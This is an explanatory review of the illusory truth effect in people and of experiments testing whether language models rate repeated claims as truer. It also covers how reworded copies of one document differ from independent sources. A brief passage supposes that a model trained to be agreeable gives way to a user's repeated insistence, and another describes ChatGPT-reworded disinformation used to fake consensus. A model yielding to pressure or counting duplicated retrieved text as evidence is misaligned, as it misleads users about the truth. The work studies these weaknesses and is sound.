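# Repetition and the illusory truth effect in language models

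## The effect in people and the terms for testing it in models

The illusory truth effect is people's tendency to judge a claim as truer because they have seen or heard it before, even though that gave them no new evidence for it. Psychologists first reported the effect in 1977 and have reproduced it many times since. Researchers now ask whether language models show a similar effect when their input repeats a claim.

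Suppose a user asks a language model which land animal is the fastest and includes a short document that says "The leopard is the fastest land animal." The right answer is the cheetah, and a model that learned this in training may well say so despite the document. The user then adds three more documents that only reword the first, such as one saying that no land animal outruns the leopard. These add no evidence, so if the model switches its answer to "the leopard", something other than evidence has changed it. Perhaps the model treats a familiar claim as a true one, which would be its version of the human effect. But it may also be treating the four documents as independent sources, copying the answer that occurs most often in the text, or going along with what the user seems to want. All of these would produce the same output. Psychologists have spent almost fifty years distinguishing between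 similar explanations in people.

### The size of the effect and how it grows

In the original experiment, reported in *Frequency and the conference of referential validity*, Hasher, Goldstein and Toppino (1977) gave their subjects 60 statements about politics, sports, the arts and other fields, and asked how certain they were that each was true or false. The statements were plausible, but few college students would have known the answers. One false statement, quoted in *That's just like, your opinion, man*, a later study of the effect on opinions, was that divorce occurs only in technically advanced societies. The subjects came back for two more sessions at two-week intervals. Some statements were repeated in each session and others were not. Ratings of the repeated statements rose, whether the statements were true or false, while ratings of the others stayed the same. The unchanged ratings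 rule out the possibility that people rate all statements as truer with practice.

A 2010 meta-analysis of 51 studies by Dechêne and colleagues measured the rise in ratings as the difference between two average ratings divided by the standard deviation of the ratings (d). *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* (Ye, Attali and colleagues, 2026) reports the 2010 results as 0.53 for repeated statements against new ones in the same session, and 0.39 for the same statements before and after repetition. The 2026 review pooled 182 studies with 31,184 participants and found an effect of 0.37, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.30 to 0.44, after correcting for the tendency of small studies to report large effects. This is a modest shift. If ratings are roughly normally distributed, a randomly chosen rating of a repeated statement exceeds a randomly chosen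 rating of a new one about 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

Ye and colleagues cite an earlier review in which 96% of studies of the effect had statistically significant results, a share so high that unpublished failures are the likely reason. *The Trajectory of Truth* (Henderson, Simons and Barr, 2021) is better protected against this bias because it is a Registered Report, meaning that the journal accepted the study's plan before the data existed. It tested 567 people immediately, one day, one week or one month after they first saw the statements, and found the effect at all four intervals. Repeated statements had an average truth rating of 4.52, compared with 4.14 for new ones.

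Most experiments repeat a statement no more than three times. In *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect*, Hassan and Barber (2021) repeated statements up to 27 times. Participants read little-known trivia, such as the length of a giraffe's pregnancy, and rated how interesting each item was. A week later they rated the same statements and an equal number of new ones for truth, from 1 (not truthful) to 6 (very truthful). The researchers used only true statements, partly to avoid leaving anyone with false beliefs.

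| Earlier exposures | Mean truth rating, experiment 1 (51 people) | Mean truth rating, experiment 2 (57 people) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.76 | 3.64 |
| 1 | 4.27 | 4.26 |
| 3 | 4.51 | not tested |
| 5 | 4.49 | not tested |
| 7 | 4.49 | not tested |
| 9 | 4.69 | 4.78 |
| 18 | not tested | 4.72 |
| 27 | not tested | 4.87 |

A single earlier exposure, so that the rating session was the second encounter, added half a point or slightly more. In the second experiment the next 26 exposures together added 0.61, about as much as the first. Hassan and Barber describe the curve as logarithmic, meaning that ratings follow log(n + 1) more closely than n, where n is the number of earlier exposures. For the average participant in the second experiment, the correlation was 0.56 with the logarithm and 0.47 with the plain count. The logarithm fits better, but still not very well. A true logarithmic curve would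 add the same amount every time n + 1 doubles, so going from 1 exposure to 27, which is nearly four doublings, should have added far more than the first exposure did. The ratings look more like one steep step followed by a plateau from about nine exposures on, and the researchers also note the levelling off. With about fifty people in each experiment, the exact shape is uncertain.

More repetition can also backfire. Hassan and Barber describe an experiment by Koch and Zerback, who embedded the claim that microcredits reduced poverty one, three, five or seven times in a newspaper interview with the founder of a loan scheme. Repetition raised belief in the claim, but also lowered belief by making readers suspect an attempt to persuade them and trust the speaker less. The trivia used in laboratory studies has no speaker with an interest in being believed, so the laboratory curve probably describes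 repetition that nobody resents.

Repetition raises ratings in general, not only ratings of truth. In the mere exposure effect, people come to like a neutral thing more after seeing it often. Hassan and Barber cite a meta-analysis in which liking rose until about 62 exposures and then fell. A rise in truth ratings is therefore evidence of illusory truth in particular only if it is not just part of a general rise in ratings.

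### Why repetition raises ratings

The most widely held explanation is based on fluency, the ease with which a person processes a statement. Reading a statement once makes it easier to read again. According to *Repetition increases belief in climate-skeptical claims, even for climate science endorsers*, people are more sensitive to such feelings of ease than to their source. Because people have met true statements more often than false ones, ease is usually a fair guide to truth, and they rely on it even when an experimenter has produced it by showing them the same statement twice.

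Two kinds of evidence support this account. First, people also rate statements as truer when the ease comes from something other than repetition, such as print that is easy to read, speech that is easy to understand, or rhyme. Second, Ye and colleagues cite work in which participants learned to associate ease with falsehood, after which repetition lowered their truth ratings. This finding is hard to explain if repetition acts on belief directly, but it fits well if people have learned to interpret the feeling of ease and can learn to interpret it differently.

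Unkelbach and Rom's referential theory mostly complements the fluency account by explaining why repetition makes a statement easier to process. In their theory, a statement links concepts that a person already holds in memory, and some of the links are weak. Repetition strengthens these links, which makes the statement more coherent and therefore easier to process. Udry and Barber add that the repetitions must mean the same thing. A sentence that mentions the leopard, speed and land animals but connects them differently should not make people more likely to believe that the leopard is fastest, whereas a faithful rewording should increase belief about as much as an exact copy.

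People could in principle notice the effect of fluency and correct for it. Psychologists attribute their failure to do so to remembering a statement's content without its source. Jacoby and colleagues had people read a list of unknown names, such as Sebastian Weisdorf, then asked them which names on a second list belonged to famous people. Participants who were asked immediately knew why Weisdorf sounded familiar and did not think he was famous. A day later, the name still sounded familiar but the reason had faded, and some thought he was famous. In 1992, Begg and colleagues argued that familiarity and recollection of the source influence judgments of truth separately, so a repeated claim can still seem more true after the listener has forgotten that the speaker was unreliable. Hassan and Barber cite them for the finding that the effect does not depend on who made the statement, and cite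 others who found it even when experimenters told participants that the source was unreliable.

### What knowledge protects against

The effect also occurs on matters about which people already have an opinion. In 2015, Fazio and colleagues found that repetition raised the truth ratings of statements that contradict common knowledge, including the one about the leopard. In 2019, Fazio, Rand and Pennycook tested claims as implausible as the earth being a perfect square, and Hassan and Barber cite the result as evidence that repetition makes even highly implausible statements seem truer. *A reproducible systematic map of research on the illusory truth effect* likewise lists known and unknown, plausible and implausible claims among those that repetition makes more believable. Ye and colleagues, however, read the literature as showing that repetition does not reliably raise the perceived truth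 of extremely implausible statements. Part of the disagreement may be over what counts as success, since a person who rates the square earth claim as slightly less false after repetition has shown the effect but still thinks the claim is false.

Knowing the relevant facts is therefore weak protection, and neither cognitive ability nor an incentive to be accurate makes much difference, according to the studies that Ye and colleagues review. Using that knowledge when first reading a statement helps much more. The pooled effect was only 0.10 when participants judged the truth of each statement at the initial exposure, compared with 0.42 when they did an unrelated task and 0.47 when they only read the statements. In a related experiment by Brashier and colleagues, cited by Hassan and Barber, people who checked facts as they read showed a smaller effect if they knew the relevant facts. The protection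 seems to wear off after about two days.

Telling people that a particular claim is false works better still. In the pooled data, people judged repeated claims that had come with such a cue slightly less true than new ones (an effect of −0.18), while they judged repeated claims without any cue more true (0.43). General warnings that some of the statements might be false made no detectable difference, whether they came before the initial reading or before the test. Among the specific cues, corrective feedback, unreliable sources and phrases such as "it is unlikely that" all reduced the effect, but a label attached to the claim had no reliable influence. Ye and colleagues urge caution about these comparisons because some of the categories contain only a few results.

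### Rewording, and one voice taken for many

Outside the laboratory, people seldom meet a claim twice in the same words. Ye and colleagues compared exact repetition with gist repetition, which keeps the core meaning but changes the wording, and found no significant difference. The average effect was 0.36 for exact repetition, based on 350 results, and 0.63 for gist repetition, based on only 16, so it would be rash to conclude that gist repetition is stronger. It is fairly safe to say that gist repetition has some effect, which suggests that repetition makes the meaning easier to process, and not merely the look of the words.

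Rewording can also make one source look like several. In *Inferring the Popularity of an Opinion From Its Familiarity*, Weaver, Garcia and colleagues (2007) studied a related judgement, how many members of a group share an opinion rather than whether the opinion is right. They gave 177 students comments from a supposed focus group of New Jersey homeowners on preserving open land. Some students read one comment by one member, some read three comments by three members, and some read the same three comments all attributed to one member. The students then estimated what share of the state's homeowners favoured preservation. The average estimate was 57% after one comment, 66% after three comments by one member, and 72% after three comments by three members.

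Across their studies, Weaver and colleagues found that one person saying a thing three times had 90% as much influence as three people saying it once each. This widely cited figure needs care because it appears to compare the estimates themselves, which were already well above zero after a single comment. In the New Jersey study, one person repeating the comment raised estimates by 9 percentage points over a single comment, about three fifths of the 15-point rise that three people produced. In a smaller study, on whether the music company Napster should hire an outside chief executive, one employee speaking three times did move the estimates about as far as three employees. Across the three studies that allowed the comparison, three people still counted for significantly more than one, so participants took some account of the number of speakers but gave it too little weight.

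The result of the New Jersey study held among the 137 of 177 students who correctly recalled the number of speakers, which suggests that it did not depend on losing track of who had spoken. In a second design, Weaver and colleagues showed 305 students an e-mail from a member of an invented Belgian party. For half of the students, the page also carried two more copies of the message, laid out to look like a quirk of the e-mail program. Those who saw the copies estimated that 44% of the party agreed with the writer, compared with 38% among those who saw the message once. The difference remained among the 271 students who knew that there was one writer and that the statements were identical. This result is most relevant to language models because the duplication was in plain view.

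Prior knowledge of a group's views kept repetition from raising estimates of support, though in one study only briefly. When the opinion came from a member of the invented party, three versions of it raised the estimate of support from 43% to 63%. Repetition had no effect when a Republican argued for a moderate line on abortion, which students knew was unpopular in the party. In a further study at Princeton, students knew that most of their fellow students opposed founding professional schools, and one student's repeated support for such schools had no effect on immediate estimates of campus opinion. But after participants had spent about five minutes on an unrelated article, repetition raised the average estimate from 3.55 to 4.37 on a seven-point scale. The students still knew the campus's views, but the connection between the familiar opinion and the one person who had voiced it had presumably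 weakened.

People can believe that a view is widely held without holding it themselves. Weaver and colleagues discuss an older experiment by Harkins and Petty, in which one student giving three arguments for compulsory exams persuaded readers no better than the same student giving one. In other settings, however, apparent agreement does affect belief, and people are poor at checking what it is based on. *The Illusion of Consensus* (Yousif, Aboody and Keil, 2019) compared conclusions that rested on several independent primary sources with conclusions that several reports had all drawn from a single primary source. Across four experiments, participants were equally confident in both. This failure differs from the one in the e-mail study because the reports were separate documents by separate writers, and readers had to ask where each writer got the information to see that the agreement rested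 on one source.

Language models make this kind of agreement easy to produce. In *The persuasive potential of AI-paraphrased information at scale*, Dash, Xu and colleagues (2025) took messages from two American disinformation campaigns, one about a stolen election and one about a planned pandemic. Twitter accounts had posted these messages repeatedly in the same words, and such posts are called CopyPasta. The researchers had ChatGPT reword them and named the result AIPasta. The rewordings were 44% more varied in vocabulary and about 7% less similar in meaning. In a preregistered experiment, with hypotheses fixed in advance, 1,200 Americans read CopyPasta, AIPasta or unrelated control posts. In the CopyPasta and AIPasta conditions, seven of every ten posts carried the campaign message.

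Neither kind of repetition significantly raised belief in the claims. For the exact claim that participants had read, the estimated gain was 0.13 points on a six-point scale from AIPasta, with a confidence interval that just included zero, and 0.006 from CopyPasta. AIPasta did raise the perceived consensus behind the broad false narrative (an estimate of 1.73, interval 0.25 to 3.21), while the estimate of 1.20 for CopyPasta was not significant. The direct comparison does not show that rewording raised perceived consensus more than copying did, since the difference was 0.53 with an interval from −0.96 to 2.02. The clearest contrast was in willingness to share a post, which CopyPasta reduced relative to the control posts and AIPasta did not, but the gap between the two treatments was only marginal. An exploratory analysis found a larger gain in belief from AIPasta among Republicans than among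 Democrats.

The absence of an effect on belief is weaker evidence than it seems. Participants mostly rejected the claims from the outset, rating the exact ones 2.48 out of 6 on average. Dash and colleagues also point out that their participants did not rate repeated and new claims side by side, as people do in the usual experiment, and that the effect of ease on judgement depends on such a contrast. The repetition was also so heavy that rewording could hardly disguise the campaign, and participants in both treatments gave the posts more than 5 out of 6 when asked whether the authors were trying to persuade them.

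### From people to models

A language model's context window is the text it can take into account while it produces an answer, including the question, any instructions, any documents, and the earlier part of the conversation. Its prior knowledge is what it answers from its training alone, which an experimenter finds by asking the question without supplying documents. In retrieval-augmented generation, which many search assistants use, a system searches a collection, puts the documents it finds into the context window, and has the model answer from them. Nothing in this procedure ensures that the documents are independent of one another, and a search for text that resembles the question can easily return five versions of one press release.

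The explanations for the effect in people do not fully apply to language models. A model has no feeling of ease, and the nearest measurable counterpart is the probability it assigns to the words of a statement. It is even harder to find a counterpart for forgetting the source. The Princeton students mistook one person's opinion for general opinion only after five minutes of distraction, but a model answering from its context window still has every document available, including any names and dates. Its situation resembles that of the students with three copies of one e-mail on the page. If repetition in the context window influences a model, forgetting the source is therefore an unlikely reason. Forgetting is a more plausible reason when the repetition is in the training data, since a model may retain a claim from training with no record of where it appeared.

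An exact copy repeats a text word for word. A paraphrase rewords it without adding evidence, and an independent source has reached its claim without copying the others. Elementary probability shows how much should hang on the difference. Let p be the probability that a source would state the claim if it were true, and q the probability that it would do so if it were false. Each independent source multiplies the odds in favour of the claim by p/q, so that n of them give

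odds after = odds before × (p/q)ⁿ.

With p = 0.6 and q = 0.2, four independent documents multiply the odds by 81. One document and three paraphrases of it multiply them by 3, the same as the document alone. If the odds against the leopard were already a thousand to one, even a factor of 81 would not make the leopard the better answer. The formula is a simplification, because someone who repeats a claim may have checked it, which gives the copy some value as evidence, and sources that share part of their information fall between copies and independent documents. It still provides a standard for judging models. A model that changes its answer as readily for paraphrases as for independent documents is miscounting evidence, whatever the mechanism. A model that changes its answer for neither may have strong and correct prior knowledge.

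Experimenters often measure how readily a model gives way by the flip rate, the share of questions on which added documents reverse its original answer. The flip threshold is the smallest number of documents needed to reverse an answer, averaged over only the answers that reversed. The two measures can conflict. If 10 answers out of 100 reverse, each after a single document, the threshold is 1, which makes the model look extremely gullible even though it kept its original answer on the other 90 questions.

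A model may change its answer after repetition for several reasons, so a test has to be designed to distinguish them. To separate illusory truth from mere exposure, the experimenter needs ratings of the same repeated statements on something other than truth, such as interest or importance. Weaver and colleagues faced this problem with people. Repetition also made participants think an opinion was more important to the group, and the researchers needed a further analysis to show that perceived importance did not account for the higher estimates of support.

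Copying was hardly a problem in the human experiments, because participants rated statements rather than supplying them. A model asked to fill in the name of an animal can answer "leopard" because the word is frequent in the context window, without making any judgement about leopards. Asking the model to rate the statement, or to choose between answers that appear equally often in the text, reduces this risk. So does asking separately what the documents claim and what is true. Telling the model to answer only from the documents invalidates the test, because a model that then answers "the leopard" is following the instruction.

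Separating the effect of repetition from that of added sources takes at least three versions of the same material, consisting of exact copies, paraphrases of one text, and independent documents that show evidence of their independence. The versions should have the same total length, since a longer context may itself affect the answer. Whether the documents reveal their common origin also matters. In *The Illusion of Consensus*, participants were as confident when the agreement came from a shared source as when it came from independent ones, and a model may likewise treat paraphrases as independent because nothing in the text shows otherwise. A model that reverses its answer under those conditions has made a mistake about sources, which is sometimes reasonable, but a reversal is harder to excuse when every copy carries the same author and date.

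When a user repeats a claim, the repetition also applies social pressure. Somebody who insists for the fourth time that the leopard is fastest has also shown displeasure with the answers so far, and a model trained to be agreeable may give way to that displeasure. In people, repetition and social pressure can have opposite effects, as with the newspaper readers who rated a claim lower once they suspected persuasion. For a model, the cleanest comparison puts the same sentences the same number of times into documents that nobody in the conversation vouches for, and into the user's own messages. Any extra reversals in the second case are then due to who is speaking.

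## Truth ratings before and after a claim is repeated

The most direct way to look for illusory truth in a language model is to give it the test psychologists use on people. Two studies do this, and both also collect ratings on scales other than truth to separate illusory truth from the mere exposure effect.

### A thousand people and a thousand simulated participants

In *Susceptibility to Influence of Large Language Models*, Griffin, Kleinberg and colleagues (2023) ran the same experiment on 1,000 British residents and 1,000 simulated participants. Each simulated participant was a fresh run of text-davinci-003, a now-obsolete version of OpenAI's GPT-3. The researchers wrote about 200 statements and kept 100 that varied in how true, interesting, cheerful and important they seemed, such as "The Slateford Aqueduct has 100 arches" and "Mark Chapman assassinated JFK".

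In the exposure phase, each participant rated 32 statements, each on one of four six-point scales: truth, interest, sentiment (from very sad to very cheerful) or importance. In the test phase, the participant rated 16 of those statements again, along with 16 new ones. The repeated statements covered every pairing of exposure scale and test scale, so a participant might rate one statement for interest and then for truth, and another for truth both times.

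Unlike human participants, text-davinci-003 kept no memory between prompts, so the researchers began the test prompt with a record of the exposure phase. This record might include, for example, the model's earlier rating of how interesting "Most frogs are green" was, a 2 (quite uninteresting). They also considered storing the exposure in the model's weights by training it further on the statements, but thought this was closer to learning facts at school than to the usual experiment.

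To describe the change in ratings, let r be a statement's average rating when new and r′ its average rating after an earlier exposure. Griffin and colleagues fitted the line

r′ = r + offset + tilt × (r − midpoint),

where the midpoint of a six-point scale is 3.5. The offset is the change for a statement that raters placed exactly in the middle of the scale when it was new. The tilt is how much that change grows or shrinks for each point that the first rating lies above the middle. If the tilt is zero, every statement gains the same amount, and if it is negative, statements that started low gain more than statements that started high.

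The estimates below cover statements that participants first rated on one scale and then on a different one.

| Scale at test | People, offset | People, tilt | Model, offset | Model, tilt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 0.26 | −0.15 | 0.54 | −0.18 |
| Interest | −0.03 | −0.13 | −0.20 | −0.12 |
| Sentiment | −0.04 | −0.06 | 0.03 | −0.19 |
| Importance | −0.11 | −0.01 | 0.00 | −0.19 |

Only the truth offsets differ reliably from zero. For people, a statement that averaged 2 when new would average about 2.5 after exposure, while one that averaged 5 would barely change. The model's offset is twice as large, but its 95% interval (0.22 to 0.95) overlaps the one for people (0.12 to 0.39), so the experiment does not show that the model was more susceptible.

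When participants rated a statement for truth in both phases, the effect vanished, with offsets of −0.07 for people and 0.00 for the model. Griffin and colleagues count this as another similarity between people and the model. The result for people agrees with the pooled finding that the effect almost disappears when they judge a statement's truth on first seeing it. A simpler explanation for the model is that it copied its earlier truth rating, which was in the record at the top of the test prompt. Copying would give an offset and a tilt of about zero, and the estimates were 0.00 and 0.02.

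The record also complicates the main result. Returning statements had earlier ratings attached and new ones did not, so the two differed in more than repetition. Listing the earlier statements without their ratings would have removed this difference, but the experiment had no such condition. One explanation of the effect in people is that they don't know why a repeated statement feels familiar. The record does rule this out for the model, which could see why each returning statement was familiar and still rated these statements as more true than before.

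The null results on the other scales hold for the offsets but less clearly for the tilts. The model's tilts for sentiment and importance are both −0.19, with 95% intervals that exclude zero, although the researchers do not mark them as significant. Exposure seems to have pulled the model's extreme ratings on these scales towards the middle without raising the average. Repetition therefore did affect the model's judgements of things other than truth, although this is not the mere-exposure effect.

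text-davinci-003 also had some odd beliefs to start with. It gave "Spiders have exactly six legs" an average truth rating of 6.0, or definitely true, where people gave 2.0. The effect of exposure varied much more from statement to statement in the model than in people, and the researchers warn that a different set of statements might have given a different result. They tried sampling sentences from Wikipedia, which would be easier to reproduce, but found them too much alike.

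The paper offers several explanations, which could all be true at once. The model's internal activity may carry some sign that it has processed a statement before, and this may make the word "true" more likely, a rough counterpart of fluency. The effect may also reflect how people use the word "true", since they often apply it to things they have heard before. Either way, the model may have learned the pattern from text written by people who were themselves subject to the effect. It may also have picked up a regularity that was never in its training text. The experiment measured only ratings, so it cannot show which of these explanations is correct.

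### One claim in five news feeds

Bouleimen, Pagan and Hannák (2026), in *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?*, ran the test in a simulated social network. Researchers increasingly use language models as the users in such simulations, including those of how misinformation spreads. The simulations are of little use if the simulated users lack the biases of real ones. Bouleimen and colleagues reused the 100 statements that Griffin and colleagues wrote and, with the help of another language model, classed 65 as false, 25 as true and 10 as opinions.

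Each run took place in a single context window. The prompt told the model that it was a user of Twitter/X and showed it five feeds of four posts each. One claim appeared in every feed, at a random position, and the other 15 posts appeared once each. After each feed, the model chose whether to reshare, comment on or ignore each post. After the last feed, it rated the repeated claim and three claims it had never seen, all on the same scale from 1 to 7. Because the four ratings shared a context window, the repeated and unseen claims had about the same amount of text before them.

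For each claim, the researchers drew ten sets of filler posts and ran each set three times. They tested four small models: Google's Gemma-3-4b-it, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and OpenAI's GPT-5-nano. They ran the first three at two settings of temperature, which controls how random the choice of each word is. This produced 336,000 ratings. The researchers dropped 155 of them, nearly all because GPT-5-nano refused to rate a claim or kept acting as a social media user.

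Bouleimen and colleagues compared language models and scales with a mixed-effects regression, which lets each statement and each feed have its own typical rating. The table gives the estimated difference in rating between repeated and unseen claims, averaged over the statements, and the label they gave each model.

| Model | Truth | Importance | Sentiment | Interest | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
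| Gemma-3-4b | +0.98 | +0.61 | +0.70 | +0.08 | illusory truth effect |
| Qwen2.5-7B | +1.01 | +1.18 | +0.38 | +0.53 | mere exposure effect |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +0.10 | −0.15 | −0.32 | −0.11 | small illusory truth effect, inverted mere exposure |
| GPT-5-nano | −0.04 (not significant) | 0.00 (not significant) | −0.08 | −0.26 | no effect on truth |

A model is labeled as showing illusory truth only if its truth ratings rise more after repetition than its ratings on every other scale. Gemma meets this condition, but Qwen does not because its importance ratings rose more than its truth ratings.

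The offset and tilt formula shows what a rise of about one point means for individual claims. On a seven-point scale the midpoint is 4, and for Gemma's truth ratings at temperature 1 the offset is 0.868 and the tilt −0.365. A claim that averaged 2 (probably false) when unseen is predicted to average

2 + 0.868 − 0.365 × (2 − 4) = 2 + 0.868 + 0.730 ≈ 3.6

after five appearances. That lies between "possibly false" and "uncertain". A claim that averaged 6 (probably true) is predicted to average

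6 + 0.868 − 0.365 × (6 − 4) = 6 + 0.868 − 0.730 ≈ 6.1.

So repetition mostly raised the ratings of claims that Gemma had rejected, and it moved them towards uncertainty more than towards acceptance. By the same formula, a repeated claim crosses the "uncertain" mark only if Gemma initially rated it above about 2.6. Bouleimen and colleagues left out statements that already averaged above 6 to check whether the top of the scale had limited how much high ratings could rise, and the estimates hardly changed.

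Gemma's rise of 0.98 points on a seven-point scale, about 16% of the scale's range, is similar to the rise in Hassan and Barber's first experiment with people. Their truth ratings on a six-point scale were 0.73 points higher after five exposures, about 15% of the range. The comparison is loose, because those people waited a week before the test and Gemma had the posts in its context.

### Whether the rise is specific to truth

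Gemma's label depends on how one compares the scales. Its offset at temperature 1 is 0.868 for truth and 0.882 for importance, so a claim in the middle of either scale gained about the same amount. The mixed-effects model gives a much larger average rise for truth because unseen claims started lower on that scale, averaging 3.78 for truth and 4.52 for importance. Importance also had the steeper tilt, −0.550, so claims that Gemma already considered important rose little. Putting the average starting points into the formula gives expected rises of about 0.95 for truth and 0.60 for importance, close to the mixed-effects model's 0.96 and 0.58 at the same temperature.

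The gap between truth and importance is therefore mostly due to the choice of these 100 statements. The order could reverse for claims that Gemma rated unimportant. For a claim that starts at 2 on both scales, the formula predicts a rise of 1.6 points in truth and 2.0 in importance. At temperature 0.1, the offset is slightly larger for truth than for importance (0.915 against 0.822), but the intervals overlap almost completely.

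Judged by their offsets at temperature 1, Gemma and Qwen look much more alike than their labels suggest. Qwen's offsets are 0.910 for truth, 1.003 for importance, 0.642 for interest and 0.451 for sentiment. Gemma's are 0.868, 0.882, 0.348 and 0.593. In both models, truth and importance ratings rose by about the same amount, and interest and sentiment ratings rose less. Bouleimen and colleagues describe Qwen's ratings as rising uniformly, but its truth rating rose about 1.4 times as much as its interest rating and twice as much as its sentiment rating.

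Importance may also be a poor control here. A post that appears in all five feeds is presumably being widely shared or promoted by a platform, which is a fair reason to think it important but a much weaker reason to think it true. A model could therefore raise its importance rating through reasonable inference, so a matching rise in truth ratings does not show that familiarity alone raised them. Interest and sentiment are cleaner controls, and both models' truth ratings rise somewhat more than their ratings for either.

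None of the four models reproduces the human pattern found by Griffin and colleagues, in which truth ratings rose with repetition and the other three ratings stayed the same. Bouleimen and colleagues recommend Gemma as the closest approximation to people for simulating misinformation, and its truth ratings do behave roughly as people's do. But its ratings of a claim's importance and cheerfulness also rise by more than half a point with repetition, which would make it a poor stand-in for those 1,000 British residents.

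Repetition also seems to affect Gemma's truth ratings only for factual claims. On the ten opinions, such as "Money can buy happiness" and "Bob Dylan is not a good singer", its ratings fell by 0.10, which is not significant, while Qwen's rose by 0.50. Ten statements are too few to say why, but some, such as "Slavery is evil", probably started near the top of the scale and had little room to rise.

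Llama's label has the weakest support of the four. The falls in importance and interest, which make up most of the "inverted mere exposure", come from the analysis that pools both temperatures. At temperature 1 alone, they shrink to −0.02 and −0.04 and are no longer significant, leaving only the fall in sentiment (−0.30) and a 0.12 rise in truth ratings.

### What the models knew already

The average truth ratings of unseen claims give a rough idea of each model's prior knowledge. A rater who knew every answer and gave false claims 1 or 2, true claims 6 or 7 and opinions 4 would average about 3.0. GPT-5-nano averaged 3.05, Qwen 3.40, Gemma 3.82 and Llama 4.60. GPT-5-nano is the only model whose average fits good knowledge of the material, and also the only one whose truth ratings did not rise with repetition (its truth tilt was 0.001).

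The other three models do not support the idea that knowledge protects a model from repetition, since Llama had the least plausible starting average and moved a tenth as much as Qwen. An average close to 3.0 is also weak evidence of knowledge, because a model could reach it by rating everything "possibly false". A better test would compare the rise on claims that each model can answer correctly when asked directly with the rise on claims that it cannot. Neither study does this.

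### Noise in the ratings and the influence of the feed

A negative tilt need not mean that repetition helps doubtful claims most. Some statements get a low average when new partly by chance, and their next average will tend to be higher whatever happens in between. If repetition added the same amount to every statement, random error in the unseen ratings would still produce a tilt of about

−(variance due to noise) ÷ (total variance of the unseen averages).

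Noise may contribute a little to Gemma's tilt of −0.365, but it cannot be the main cause. To explain the whole tilt, noise would have to account for more than a third of the differences between statements. Each unseen average covers about 90 ratings from about 30 different feeds. Across the three models with downloadable weights, the typical ratings of statements had a standard deviation of about 1.1. If Gemma's truth ratings vary about as much between statements, individual ratings would need a standard deviation of about 4.6 to make the averages that noisy, but the largest possible on a seven-point scale is 3.

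The tilts in the earlier experiment are smaller, and each statement's average there came from only about 40 unexposed ratings, so noise matters more. But if noise explained the tilts, the same negative tilt should have appeared when participants rated the same statement for truth twice. The estimates in that case were 0.05 for people and 0.02 for the model, though their intervals are wide enough that noise may still contribute.

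Bouleimen and colleagues attribute 24.3% of the variance in ratings to differences between statements, 25.3% to differences between simulated feeds, and only 6.4% to repetition, the choice of scale and the choice of model combined. They did not investigate which features of a feed affected the ratings. One guess is that a claim about a river looks more credible among other plausible claims about geography than next to "Trains dream of being planes".

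The three repeat runs of each feed, by contrast, gave practically identical ratings, even at temperature 1. The repeats therefore probably add very little information, which would make the 336,000 ratings equivalent to about 112,000 distinct ones. The main analysis counts each rating separately, which could make its standard errors too small by a factor of up to √3, about 1.7. The truth effects for Gemma and Qwen are about 35 times their standard errors, so they would remain significant after correction. Llama's truth effect is 3.5 times its standard error and would be about 2.0 times after the largest correction, at the edge of significance.

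Another weakness of the feed design is that the model read each repeated claim five times and also chose how to respond to it each time. In the published sample conversation, the repeated claim is that a small number of women have tetrachromatic vision and so see more colours. The model ignored the post in the first three feeds, reshared it in the last two, and then rated the claim 5, possibly true. A model that has reshared a claim may rate it higher to stay consistent. Correcting a claim could likewise lower its rating, and in the same conversation the model corrected a post that called the Orange-tufted Spiderhunter a fish. The model had no chance to respond to the unseen claims before rating them. Sorting the repeated claims by whether the model had reshared, ignored or corrected them would show how much of the rise comes from the model's own behaviour.

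The study also cannot show how the effect grows with repetition. Posts that appeared once were never rated, so there are no ratings between zero and five exposures. In people, the first exposure produces most of the effect, and it would be useful to know whether one post shifts Gemma's ratings almost as much as five.

### Larger and reasoning models

Both studies used models far below the best available in late 2026. Bouleimen and colleagues knew of only one earlier study that tested illusory truth in language models directly, the one on text-davinci-003. They chose small models because simulations with many agents need speed, and they leave larger models and reasoning models to later work. Their pilot included a small reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, but they dropped it because its step-by-step explanations exceeded the limit on answer length. They also dropped two versions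 of Mistral 7B, one because it kept commenting on the posts instead of rating claims and the other because its answers were hard to process automatically.

The researchers suggest that susceptibility depends more on training decisions than on a model's size or family. The experiment cannot establish this because its four models differ in size, maker, training data and fine-tuning. Size could still matter, and the researchers propose comparing models of different sizes within one family. They also suggest that safety training in larger commercial models may suppress human-like biases and lead to more null results like GPT-5-nano's, but the experiment does not show that safety training caused that result.

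*CogBias* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a broader benchmark, does not fill this gap. Its 11 categories of bias include "familiarity and fluency", defined as judging repeated statements to be more true, but the researchers did not test that category. They grouped the categories into four families and chose one existing dataset to represent each. They tested GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B, two of which are far larger than the models in the news-feed study. For the family that contains illusory truth, they measured whether a model's choice between two answers depended on which came first. It did in 30% of cases for GPT-4o-mini, 56% for Llama and 66% for Qwen.

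The same caution applies to the benchmark's experiments on the models' internal activity. Huang and colleagues looked for a direction in each model's activity that separates prompts encouraging a bias from prompts discouraging it, and subtracted that direction while the model was answering. For this family, the prompts were about whether events that are easy to recall are really more frequent, which is close to fluency in people, but the outcome measured was again the effect of answer order. Subtracting the learned direction lowered Llama's bias score by 0.116, which was not significantly different from the 0.087 reduction from subtracting random directions, so this result would not have identified an internal signal of familiarity even if the items had involved repeated claims.

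## Reworded copies of one document against independent documents

The rating experiments repeated a claim without indicating its source. When a model answers from retrieved documents, the weight it should give to agreement among them depends on whether they are independent.

### What agreement is worth

Suppose a claim has a 10% chance of being true, which is odds of 1 to 9. As in the earlier calculation, each independent document that asserts the claim multiplies the odds by 3. One document raises the probability to 25%. Three independent documents multiply the odds by 27 and raise the probability to 75%, while three rewordings of one document leave it at 25%.

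Sources that share part of their information fall between these two cases. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (Shao, Rezaei and Kamali, 2026) calculates exactly how many independent reports three agreeing reports from one source are worth in a simple case. The source forms an imperfect view of a yes/no fact and issues three reports, each of which may misstate that view. Every report is right 65% of the time, so an independent one multiplies the odds by 0.65/0.35, or about 1.86. The paper varies the correlation between the correctness of two reports from the source. The last column applies the paper's values to a claim with a starting probability of 10%.

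| Correlation between reports | Independent reports that three are worth | Probability after three agreeing reports |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent errors) | 3.00 | 42% |
| 0.3 | 1.70 | 24% |
| 0.6 | 1.27 | 20% |
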